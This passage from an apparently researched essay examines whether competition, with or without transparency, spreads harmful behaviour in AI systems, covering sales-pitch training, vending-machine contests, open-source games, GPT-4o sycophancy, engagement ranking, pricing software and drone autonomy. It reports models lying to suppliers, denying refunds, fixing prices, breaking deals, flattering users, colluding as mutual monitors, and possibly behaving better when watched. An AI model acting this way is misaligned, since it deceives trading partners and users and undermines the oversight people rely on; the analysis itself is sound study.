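They also checked GPT-4o's judgements by hand, using ten positive and ten negative examples for each kind of harm. Agreement was good except on unsafe encouragement. But ten negative examples are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of one or two per cent, which is about the rate at which the sales check found misrepresentation.

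People also preferred the trained model's pitches. In a test with 38 valid participants and 49 pairs of product descriptions, they chose the version by Llama trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). El and Zou overstate the certainty of this result by treating the choices as independent, although each person made many of them. The result is evidence that training made the pitches more persuasive, but not that false claims were the reason.

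No direct replication of *Moloch's Bargain* appears to exist yet. A related experiment in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) trained a model with 50 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for serving a business's interests. Its deception rate rose by only two percentage points, which was not a statistically clear change.

### What the audience could not see

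In *Moloch's Bargain*, the objective was fully transparent to the trainers, because they chose it. The buyers could guess that a sales pitch was meant to sell, but they never saw the product description, so they couldn't know that the claim about silicone was invented. They could choose the other seller, but they couldn't check its claims either, much as buyers in Akerlof's market for used cars can't judge the quality of the cars.

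Populist language is different because it is fully visible to the voters who read it. It increased in all eight comparisons across two models, two methods and two audiences. This is the closest the study comes to showing that competition can spread something harmful even when voters can see it. El and Zou object to populist language because it can divide society and erode trust in institutions, and those harms also fall on people who didn't vote for it. But they accept that populism can reflect genuine public sentiment, and their check counted phrases without measuring whether they caused harm.

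OpenAI refused to fine-tune GPT-4o mini for El and Zou's election task, but let them train it for sales and social media. The same rule would apply to a rival campaign, though it could still use an open model, as El and Zou did.

### Rival vending machines

The company Andon Labs tests language models by having them run simulated vending machines. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the solo version, in which a model manages stock, prices and suppliers for a simulated year, and its score is the average of five runs. The model starts with $500, and TechFeed reports that only the final bank balance counts. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines in the same place and can email, trade with and pay one another. Because Andon Labs doesn't train the models on the results, the Arena can show how existing models compete but not how competition would change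 them.

In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 in the solo version, according to Futurism, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged just under $5,500. According to Claude World, Opus 4.6 got a 40% price cut by telling a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, when it had also bought from the supplier's competitors. In the Arena, it persuaded all three of its rivals to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water.

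Later models don't show a steady improvement.

- **April.** Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays a claim by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that his company's GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied customers refunds. Altman has an obvious interest in that comparison.
- **May.** Andon Labs (2026) found Opus 4.8 more aligned than the recent Claude models before it, but also much worse at the task than Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The company described it as "scared of getting caught", so it may have behaved better because it expected someone to be watching.
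- **June.** Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a step back towards the earlier models. Distill Intelligence summarises the results as price-fixing in most runs and disappointing earnings.
- **July.** OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 competed in one Arena round, in which they began to coordinate prices.

Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of the July round. All three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

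According to TechFeed, Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) lists Opus 5 as having the highest balance, at $11,182, but TechFeed attributes that figure to the solo version.

Dishonest models did not consistently earn more than honest ones. The more honest Opus 4.8 earned less than its predecessor, but GPT-5.5 reportedly won without cheating, and Fable 5 fixed prices and still did poorly. These few models also differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't show whether lying increases profit.

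A broken agreement can also be good for people, so the number of broken promises measures dishonesty but is a poor measure of human welfare. Sol cheated its rivals by breaking a price-fixing agreement and selling at $2.14, but its customers paid a cent less than they would have if it had kept its word. Lies to suppliers and refused refunds, by contrast, take money directly from the other party to a trade.

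The competitors knew that their rivals were AI systems, though pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine, and each could reasonably assume that the others wanted money. But Sol's rivals didn't know it was about to undercut them, and the supplier who gave Opus 4.6 a discount didn't know about the model's other orders. If everyone could have read everyone else's emails and accounts, both tricks would probably have failed.

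*AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* describes worse misconduct in the Arena than in the solo version. Rivalry may be the reason, but the Arena also gives each model more parties to deceive and more ways to reach them. The article notes that the models knew they were in a simulation, and they might behave differently with real customers.

Telling a model that it may deceive can make it less successful. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), language models bid against each other over several turns. The stronger models without extended reasoning won 80% of contests when their instructions didn't mention deception and 66% when the instructions allowed it. They deceived more often when it was allowed, and a measure of deception density rose from 0.36 to 0.62. The agents had not yet had any chance to adapt to competition.

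### Models that read each other's programs

In the vending simulation, a seller has to guess what its rivals will do. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) instead had language models write programs that read each other's code before acting, like those in Tennenholtz's games.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether models could understand such code. They took 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the game about two firms and their supervisors. For each program, a model had to predict whether it would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after they replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings.

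Agents based on the model Kimi K2 then wrote programs to play against each other. Between matches, an agent could read its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. During a match, each program also received the opponent's current code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the agents one of three instructions: to maximise their score, to do so as cooperatively as possible, or to do so using deception wherever it helped.

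The agents played the prisoner's dilemma and a "Coin Game", in which two players collect coloured coins on a grid. A player gains one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses two points.

All three types of agent generally scored best against the cooperative agents, which lost some points to exploitation, but not many. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they made much use of code designed to mislead, but they did not substantially outscore their opponents.

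Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used these scores to calculate what would happen if types with above-average scores became more common. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers eventually took over from any mixed starting population. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation did better in the prisoner's dilemma because a simple program that copies the opponent's last move works well, whereas cooperation in the Coin Game, which is played on a grid, is harder to write into code.

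The agents could see each other's code but not each other's objectives. The deceptive agents had instructions to build in deception without revealing it in the code, and their opponents couldn't see those instructions or the plan behind the program. The programs used the opponent's code most in the first match and relied more on past behaviour afterwards. The experiment had no version with hidden code, so it doesn't show how much of the cooperation came from the code being visible.

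*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaces code with strategies written in plain language. One player, the "dictator", reads the other's strategy and then either splits 60 units equally or takes them all. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both strategies and decides what the dictator's strategy implies. Nine strategies play both roles against one another and against themselves.

Glass values an amount *v* at ln(1 + *v*), so each extra unit adds less value than the one before. Sharing then lowers the dictator's value by ln 61 − ln 31, or about 0.68, and raises the other player's by ln 31, or about 3.43. A strategy can therefore share about five times without a net loss if that persuades one more dictator to share with it.

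On the decisions Glass reports, the best strategy, which shares with exactly the players that would share with it, scored about 59. A strategy that always shares scored about 48, because several others took from it. A strategy that always takes scored about 40, because only the always-sharing strategy gave it anything.

The taker did badly partly because seven of the nine strategies were conditional and could recognise it. Among players who always share, a taker would have come first. The second-placed strategy took even from players who always share, to punish them for supporting takers. When strategies are visible, players can therefore punish generous players as well as selfish ones.

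Glass also describes a 2013 tournament between ordinary programs that could read each other's code. The top three ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Language models seem much better at using such information, although they can still misread a strategy.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) vary the level of transparency in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, though they use formal programs rather than language models. Each program receives probabilities about which program it is facing. Under full transparency these identify the opponent exactly, and under no transparency they are the same for every opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency increased both the cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the cooperation that selection produced.

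But cooperation in their model represents collusion between AI systems assigned to check each other. Each system would gain by reporting the other, but both do better if neither reports than if both do. Letting such systems read each other could help them agree to stay silent, which would harm the people who rely on the checks.

### Varying transparency alone

None of the experiments with language models changes only what the competitors and their customers can see. The simulated buyers in *Moloch's Bargain* also can't discover after the sale that a claim was false, warn others or avoid the seller next time. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise invented facts, but add that simulated buyers would be quite realistic if AI assistants came to do people's shopping. Their results show that this kind of training can make some false claims more common, but not that a real market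 would keep rewarding them.

The small size of the models also limits the results. A more capable model might be better at persuading people honestly, or at misleading them without saying anything strictly false, and we can't tell which from tests on 8-billion-parameter models. The vending results come from much stronger models, which deceived suppliers and rivals without any extra training for the task.

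An experiment that tells an agent to seek profit shows what the agent will do for an owner who wants profit. It isn't evidence that competition creates that objective, because the experimenters supplied it. An experiment on selection must also let the results affect which behaviour spreads. El and Zou's training does this, while Andon Labs' contest only ranks the models that enter it.

A better experiment could start from El and Zou's sales task and train copies of one model for four groups of buyers:

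1. The first group sees only the two sales pitches.
2. The second also reads the objective that the sellers are trained to pursue.
3. The third also reads the true product description.
4. The fourth also learns about any harm to outsiders.

The sellers would get the same products, rewards and amount of training in every group. Buyers given less information would also read irrelevant text to make their prompts equally long, in case prompt length alone changed their choices. Researchers would repeat the training several times for each group and test the final pitches on real people.

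The sellers would also need a way to harm someone outside the trade. For example, they could choose how loud to make a speaker, with buyers preferring louder speakers that disturb the neighbours. If false claims became rarer once buyers could read the description, those claims depended on opacity. The noise did not depend on opacity if the speakers stayed just as loud after everyone learned how the noise affected the neighbours. A fifth group, with the same information as the fourth, could let the neighbours charge the seller for noise, which would test whether people need power as well as information.

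The experiment would need about 6,700 pitches per group, rather than the 1,024 El and Zou tested, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misrepresentation from 0.91% to 1.43% at the usual 5% significance level.

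## Commercial systems whose objectives are known

Nobody has run that experiment, but some companies have kept competing after the public learned what their systems optimise. They include makers of agreeable chatbots, social media platforms that rank posts by expected engagement, and sellers that let software set their prices.

Some users of these systems knowingly accept a harm because they like the product. Others want to avoid a harm but can't do so alone, because it depends on what everybody else does. Some harm falls on people who never chose the product. A well-informed customer can avoid a harm that comes only from their own use, but information alone does much less to prevent the other harms.

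### How GPT-4o came to flatter people

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more "sycophantic", meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

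*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how the company chose this version. Engineers made many candidates, and OpenAI gave the best few to small groups of users. Users preferred the answers from one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back every day. OpenAI released it even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to praise people and keep them talking.

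The two accounts differ on how clearly OpenAI saw the problem. OpenAI says some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy in its release process. According to three employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the tone team had set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy.

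Choosing HH was a small case of selection, with versions of one model competing for users' approval inside one company. But the users who clicked the thumbs-up button presumably didn't know they were training the model to flatter people, and OpenAI, which knew the objective, didn't foresee how far the flattery would go. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the problem, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The April update is therefore weak evidence for harmful selection under full transparency.

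Users complained about the extreme flattery as soon as they saw it. When one mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. However, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company went back to a version from late March that Altman had also called too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

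Some users may have been severely harmed. The same investigation found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Case reports like these can't establish how many of the crises would have happened without the chatbot, but they show why whether users return each day is a poor measure of whether the product is good for them.

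### The demand for its return

The events of August 2025 come closer to a test of informed choice, because newspapers had been writing about GPT-4o's flattery for months. OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Many users were furious, and TechRadar's *'We hear you'* quotes one who wrote in a public question session that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the company gave paying customers the old model back within days.

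So customers who could have known about the flattery pressured OpenAI to restore GPT-4o. But it's less clear that they wanted the flattery. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English #keep4o posts from nine days in August. About 27% expressed an attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work. Other posts objected to OpenAI taking away the choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence about ChatGPT's users in general.

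*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted a much larger set of about 57,000 posts by theme. The two biggest themes each made up about 15% of the posts. One was people's experiences with GPT-4o, and the other was OpenAI's response and whether users could trust it. People who miss GPT-4o's warm tone or its help with writing may not want it to call all their ideas brilliant.

Users' attachment to a model can make it harder to remove. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can influence its users to oppose its withdrawal. Hendrycks's argument about systems that are costly to switch off also applies if users will complain or cancel when the model is withdrawn, even if the model has no hidden goal or wish to survive.

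OpenAI was still able to retire GPT-4o, and removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users were choosing it each day. The other users had not necessarily rejected it, since people had to pay for access and then pick it over the default, and 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could be hundreds of thousands of people. The company also said that the protests had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot is. Some of what people liked about GPT-4o therefore carried over to later models.

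Competition pushed OpenAI in the same direction. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. He wrote that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. By then, the company knew that some users had come to harm and that flattery could bring people back.

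This shows pressure to make the chatbot more agreeable, but it does not show that OpenAI responded by making a harmful one. GPT-5 had been less agreeable in August, despite the competition. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the advocacy group Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. By November, OpenAI also faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, which could make harm to users expensive for the company even if users kept coming back.

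### Do people prefer a flattering adviser?

Controlled experiments can separate flattery from the other things that people liked about GPT-4o. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how common flattery was in 11 language models. One test used 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong every time, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. They also approved of 47% of a set of questionable actions, which included lying about having sent documents and forging a signature.

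Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, participants spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table shows how much the flattering version changed their answers on seven-point scales.

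| | Imagined dispute, style varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People preferred the adviser that made them less willing to repair the relationship. Some of the harm falls on the other person in the quarrel, who didn't choose the chatbot and may never know it was used. When participants wrote letters to the other person, 75% of those who had received the chatbot's critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the flattering one.

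The comparison exaggerates the appeal of flattery, though. The instructions for the live chats, given in an earlier version of the work (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), required the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Most people would dislike talking to such a chatbot. The experiments had no neutral adviser, partly because readers tended to take a neutral reply as approval, so the results can't show that people prefer flattery to a fair and tactful answer.

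They also don't show what people would choose if they could see the flattery. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Participants trusted the AI less, but its flattery influenced them just as much. Knowing that an adviser is an AI doesn't tell you that somebody instructed it to agree with you, and participants often described the flattering replies as "objective" or "honest". Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences may shift once people can see the flattery, just as people stop trusting a friend whose compliments turn out to be insincere.

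Switching providers would protect users less if every provider had the same fault. The 11 models came from seven developers, and the theorem about a user with several misaligned AIs showed that competition doesn't cancel a bias that all providers share. Competition for users could have produced this shared bias, but so could the common practice of training models on people's immediate ratings, which a monopolist might also use.

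### A feed that its readers didn't quite choose

Social media companies rank posts by predicting what each user will do with them. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a post or linger on it for at least two minutes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested how ranking by predicted engagement affected people's feeds.

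In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts that the person followed. Participants rated all these posts in random order, without first seeing them in their feeds. Because people choose whom to follow, comparing the two sets shows what the ranking added to their own choices.

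The effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much results vary. An increase of 0.47, for example, would lift an average result above about 68% of the results in the chronological feed, if those results followed a bell curve.

| What participants rated | Change under engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the posts | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political posts | +0.24 |
| Hostility in political posts towards the other side | +0.24 |
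| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such posts, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such posts, politics only | −0.18 |

Experiments at Twitter found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. But participants liked the political posts it selected less than those in the chronological feed, and liked its overall selection only slightly more. What people click on can therefore differ from what they say they want, and a company that sells advertising has a reason to rank posts by clicks.

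Giving readers exactly what they say they want wouldn't be enough. Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the posts that each person rated most highly. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement feed, but mainly because it dropped posts from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Readers may accept or even enjoy that hostility, but it harms the people it targets and perhaps politics in general.

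The size of this harm is uncertain. The audit measured feelings immediately after each post, and Milli and colleagues point to experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on political polarisation after up to three months. The audit's participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter's users as a whole. But if writers learn to produce whatever the ranking rewards, the chronological feed will have become angrier too, and an audit at a single point in time will miss part of the effect.

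### Publishing the ranking code

The audit took place before Twitter published ranking code later in 2023, so it doesn't show how people behave once they can read the code. The company, now called X, had not meaningfully updated that code in three years, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk promises to open-source X's algorithm in the next few days* (2026). In January 2026 X published the code of a new system, and Musk, the owner, promised a new release every four weeks, according to PPC Land (2026).

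The new system replaced hand-written rules with a neural network based on Grok, the language model made by Musk's company xAI. It still selects the posts that users are most likely to engage with. X therefore kept the objective even after publication let rivals, users and regulators read it.

A reader can also learn less from this code than from the old version. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, notes that earlier versions openly revealed a preference for Musk's own posts. Such a bias is easy to find in a written rule. The new code shows X's objective more clearly than the system's behaviour, because somebody has to test a network that learned its ranking from data to see how it behaves, even if the company has published every line of code.

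To find out whether publication changed the feed, researchers would have to run an audit like Milli and colleagues' before and after a release, and compare the results with those from a platform that published nothing. Without that, it's hard to tell whether the readers of the code had no effect or a small one.

Users could avoid Twitter's ranking by switching to a chronological feed. Someone who knows this and stays with the ranked feed has accepted it in some sense, although habit and default settings make that consent fairly weak. Leaving the platform is harder, because other people are still on it.

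### A platform that its users would pay to leave together

Economists usually measure a product's value to someone by asking how much they would have to be paid to give it up. This assumes that the product doesn't affect people who don't use it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption in experiments with American college students, with real money at stake.

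The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026) gives the average values students placed on four weeks of TikTok under different conditions. In one, the student would leave TikTok while everyone else stayed. In another, TikTok would disappear for students across the whole campus.

| Condition | Average value of access |
|---|---|
| Everyone else stays | $55 |
| Fewer other people use it | $39 |
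| The whole campus leaves, current users' answers | −$24 |
| The whole campus leaves, non-users' answers included | −$43 |

A typical TikTok user would want $55 to quit while everyone else stayed, but would pay $24 for everyone to quit, themselves included. The $79 difference is the user's cost of being the only one to miss out. Bursztyn and colleagues call this situation a product market trap, and found one for Instagram too.

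Each student could read these results, agree that TikTok makes students worse off, and still open the app, for much the same reason that the two firms both dropped their human supervisors. To stop using it, the students would need an agreement that covered the whole campus and somebody to enforce it. Their position is like that of the city harmed by factory smoke in Coase's example, except that the students also cause the harm.

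Non-users are harmed too. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the research, reports that students without accounts would pay $67 for others to leave TikTok and $39 for others to leave Instagram. These students have already refused the product, so better information about it can't help them.

This experiment comes closer than any other evidence from consumer products to showing a harm that persists even when users are fully informed. Its main weakness as evidence about AI is that it didn't vary the ranking. Students might be equally trapped on a platform that showed posts in chronological order, because the trap depends on where their friends are. Better ranking could deepen the trap by making the platform harder to ignore, but the experiment didn't test this. College students are also unusually exposed to what their peers are doing, so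 other adults might value the platforms differently.

### Software that sets prices

Sellers use pricing software to increase their profits, and their rivals and customers know this. The danger is that several such programs may learn to keep prices high together, without any agreement that a court could recognise.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. No public record showed which stations used the software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in a station's behaviour, such as more frequent price changes or faster reactions to rivals. Stations that adopted the software raised their margins by about 9% on average, but only if they had competitors nearby. In places with exactly two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted it and rose by about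 28% if both did.

Stations without competitors did not gain, which suggests that the software raised margins by weakening competition rather than by predicting demand better. Margins began to rise only about a year after both competing stations had adopted it, which would fit programs that slowly learned not to undercut each other. But Assad and colleagues had to guess which stations used the software, and they couldn't examine how it worked.

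Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) built their own market in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, so they could look more closely. They had copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over many rounds. The instructions asked for long-run profit and didn't mention collusion, and the models couldn't send each other messages, unlike those in the vending machine contests. The models still settled on prices well above the competitive level. Small changes in the instructions greatly affected how high prices went, and the models' written plans often included concerns about starting a price war. An owner could therefore get a collusive agent by accident, from instructions that look harmless.

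Sellers can keep prices high more easily when they can see and respond to each other's prices quickly. Two sellers with the same profits as the two firms with supervisors can do so under the same condition, that each values next round's profit at least two thirds as much as this round's. This assumes that a rival notices undercutting after one round. If the rival takes four rounds to notice, the required value rises from two thirds to about 90%. Pricing software can check a competitor's prices within minutes, so a firm that undercuts its rival has almost no time to profit from it.

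This kind of visibility was central to the case against RealPage, an American company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department and several states sued it in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data about their rents and leases, and that the software used the data to help all of them charge more. RealPage denied breaking the law. Under a settlement that the department proposed in November 2025, the company would stop using rivals' current private data to recommend rents, and could train its models on such data only when it was at least a year old. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine.

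Tenants knew that their landlords wanted higher rents, but they couldn't see the data that the landlords were allegedly sharing. That sharing would have made the landlords unusually transparent to one another. Switching landlords may not help a tenant, since the next one may use the same software. The proposed remedy reduces what rival landlords can learn about one another, rather than giving tenants more information.

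Since November 2025, a New York state law has required many sellers to disclose when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price. A shopper who sees the notice can compare prices elsewhere or shop without logging in. But the law doesn't limit the price, and a petrol station that uses an algorithm to charge every driver the same amount wouldn't have to disclose anything. New York went further with landlords and banned software that coordinates rents.

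### When governments made prices public

Government efforts to make prices transparent have sometimes left buyers worse off. In 1993 the Danish competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms actually charged for ready-mixed concrete. Builders had been negotiating confidential discounts, and the authority hoped that publishing prices would increase competition. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that average prices rose by 15–20% within a year. They could not explain the rise by higher costs or a building boom. They attribute it to the loss of secret discounts, since a firm could no longer offer one customer a lower price without its rivals finding out and responding.

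A similar test began in Chile in 2012, when petrol stations had to start posting their prices on a government website that both drivers and rival stations could read. *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* (Luco, 2019) estimated the policy's effect by comparing regions that it reached at different times. Stations' margins rose by roughly a tenth on average, but by less in areas where drivers searched for prices more, so the website could help or hurt drivers depending on who used it.

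Disclosure has also lowered prices. Israel made large supermarket chains publish all their prices online from 2015. Ater and Rigbi, in *Price Transparency, Media, and Informative Advertising*, estimate that prices then fell by about 4–5%. Journalists compared the chains, and cheaper chains used the comparisons in their advertising, so few shoppers had to study the data themselves to find a reason to switch.

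These policies revealed prices, not the objectives of the people or programs that set them, and concrete firms in the 1990s were not using AI. The policies are still evidence that more visibility does not always protect the public. Sellers can use public information to watch each other, and they usually have more at stake in each price than any one buyer does. Publicity can discipline sellers when buyers can easily compare prices and leave, but otherwise it may help sellers more than buyers.

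## Military competition and the removal of human approval

Governments can change the rules for all petrol stations or supermarkets at once, but no authority can do the same for armies at war. If a safeguard makes an army less effective, an army that keeps it may lose ground to an enemy that drops it. One such safeguard is human approval, where a weapon finds a target, shows it to a person and waits for permission to attack.

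Human approval takes time. Suppose missiles flying at 300 metres a second come over the horizon 15 kilometres from a ship. They will arrive in 50 seconds. If an officer needs 20 seconds to assess each missile and approve a shot at it, the officer can deal with two missiles but not three. An enemy who knows about the approval rule has a reason to fire three, so the rule puts the ship at greater risk when it is public. Navies faced this problem decades ago and bought guns that fire by themselves once a person has switched them to automatic.

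Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to speed up the automation of warfare and leave less time for decisions in a crisis. They worry that governments might let AI launch nuclear weapons, and think this could appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Several governments have given assurances that they won't delegate launches in this way, but it's unclear whether every nuclear power would keep to them.

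### Jamming and drones in Ukraine

Jamming can put drones that need human approval at a disadvantage even when there is plenty of time to give it. In Ukraine, both armies rely heavily on first-person-view (FPV) drones, whose pilots steer by watching video from the drone's camera. A jammer drowns out the pilot's commands with radio noise. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so noise from a jammer 100 metres from the drone is 10,000 times as strong as commands sent at the same power from 10 kilometres away. Pilots tend to lose control just before impact, when they need it most. Trees and hills can also cut the link as the drone descends.

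Terminal guidance keeps the drone on course without the link. The pilot flies towards a target and marks it on the screen, and software on the drone then tracks the target's image and steers until impact. If the software takes over at 500 metres and the drone flies at 90 kilometres an hour, the software steers for the last 20 seconds. During that time, the pilot may be unable to call off the attack if an ambulance pulls up beside the target.

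| Decision | Piloted drone | Drone with terminal guidance | Weapon that selects its own targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to look | Person | Person | Person |
| What to attack | Person | Person | Software |
| Whether to call it off at the end | Person, if the link holds | Person, if the link holds | Possibly nobody |

Guidance software is worth more when jamming is heavier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone hits its target 75% of the time if its link to the pilot survives. If the link fails, a purely piloted drone always misses, while one with the software still hits half the time. When 90% of links survive, the software raises the hit rate from 67.5% to 72.5%. When only 30% survive, it raises the rate from 22.5% to 57.5%, and the army needs fewer than two drones per hit on average instead of more than four. Under heavy jamming, the side with the software would have this advantage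 even if each army knew exactly what the other's drones do.

Drones can also resist jamming without autonomy. Both armies fly drones that unreel a thin optical fibre, which carries video and commands that radio jammers can't block, so the pilot stays in control until impact. The cable adds weight, limits the drone's range and can snag, but some units accept these drawbacks. Making the software's workings public could also reduce its advantage, since an enemy who knows how it recognises a target can try to fool it with smoke, netting or decoys.

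### What the hit rates can support

Published figures come from sources with different interests in the results. Watling and Reynolds (2025), independent researchers at the Royal United Services Institute in London, estimated in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* that 60–80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets. The estimate covers FPV drones in general and doesn't isolate the effect of guidance software.

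In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Bondar (2025), of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimates that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Her institute is independent of the manufacturers, but she drew on interviews with Ukrainians involved in the work, so the estimate may partly reflect their beliefs.

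The official figures are similar. Max Makarchuk of Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology agency, told Reuters in October 2024 that most FPV units hit 30–50% of their targets and new pilots as few as 10%. He predicted about 80% for drones with AI. The American-German manufacturer Auterion said in July 2025 that it would send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year, but that figure doesn't measure how many kits soldiers used or how many targets they hit.

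None of these figures comes from a comparison of drones with and without the software against similar targets on the same part of the front. The best pilots may get the new equipment first, which would make the software look more effective than it is. The figures are consistent with the idea that jamming gives more autonomous drones an advantage, but they don't establish how large that advantage is.

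They also concern limited autonomy. Ukraine's security service said that some of the drones in its June 2025 attack on Russian airbases lost their signal and used AI to continue along planned routes. By that account, people had chosen the targets beforehand. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, describes weapons with autonomous functions in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East as having varying degrees of human oversight. The better-documented cases from Ukraine show armies giving up control of the last few seconds of an attack, but are much weaker evidence that armies have let software choose whom to attack.

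### Anthropic's two restrictions

A dispute in the United States tested whether a military buyer would accept a written limit on autonomy. The parties were Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out much of the history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for military work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

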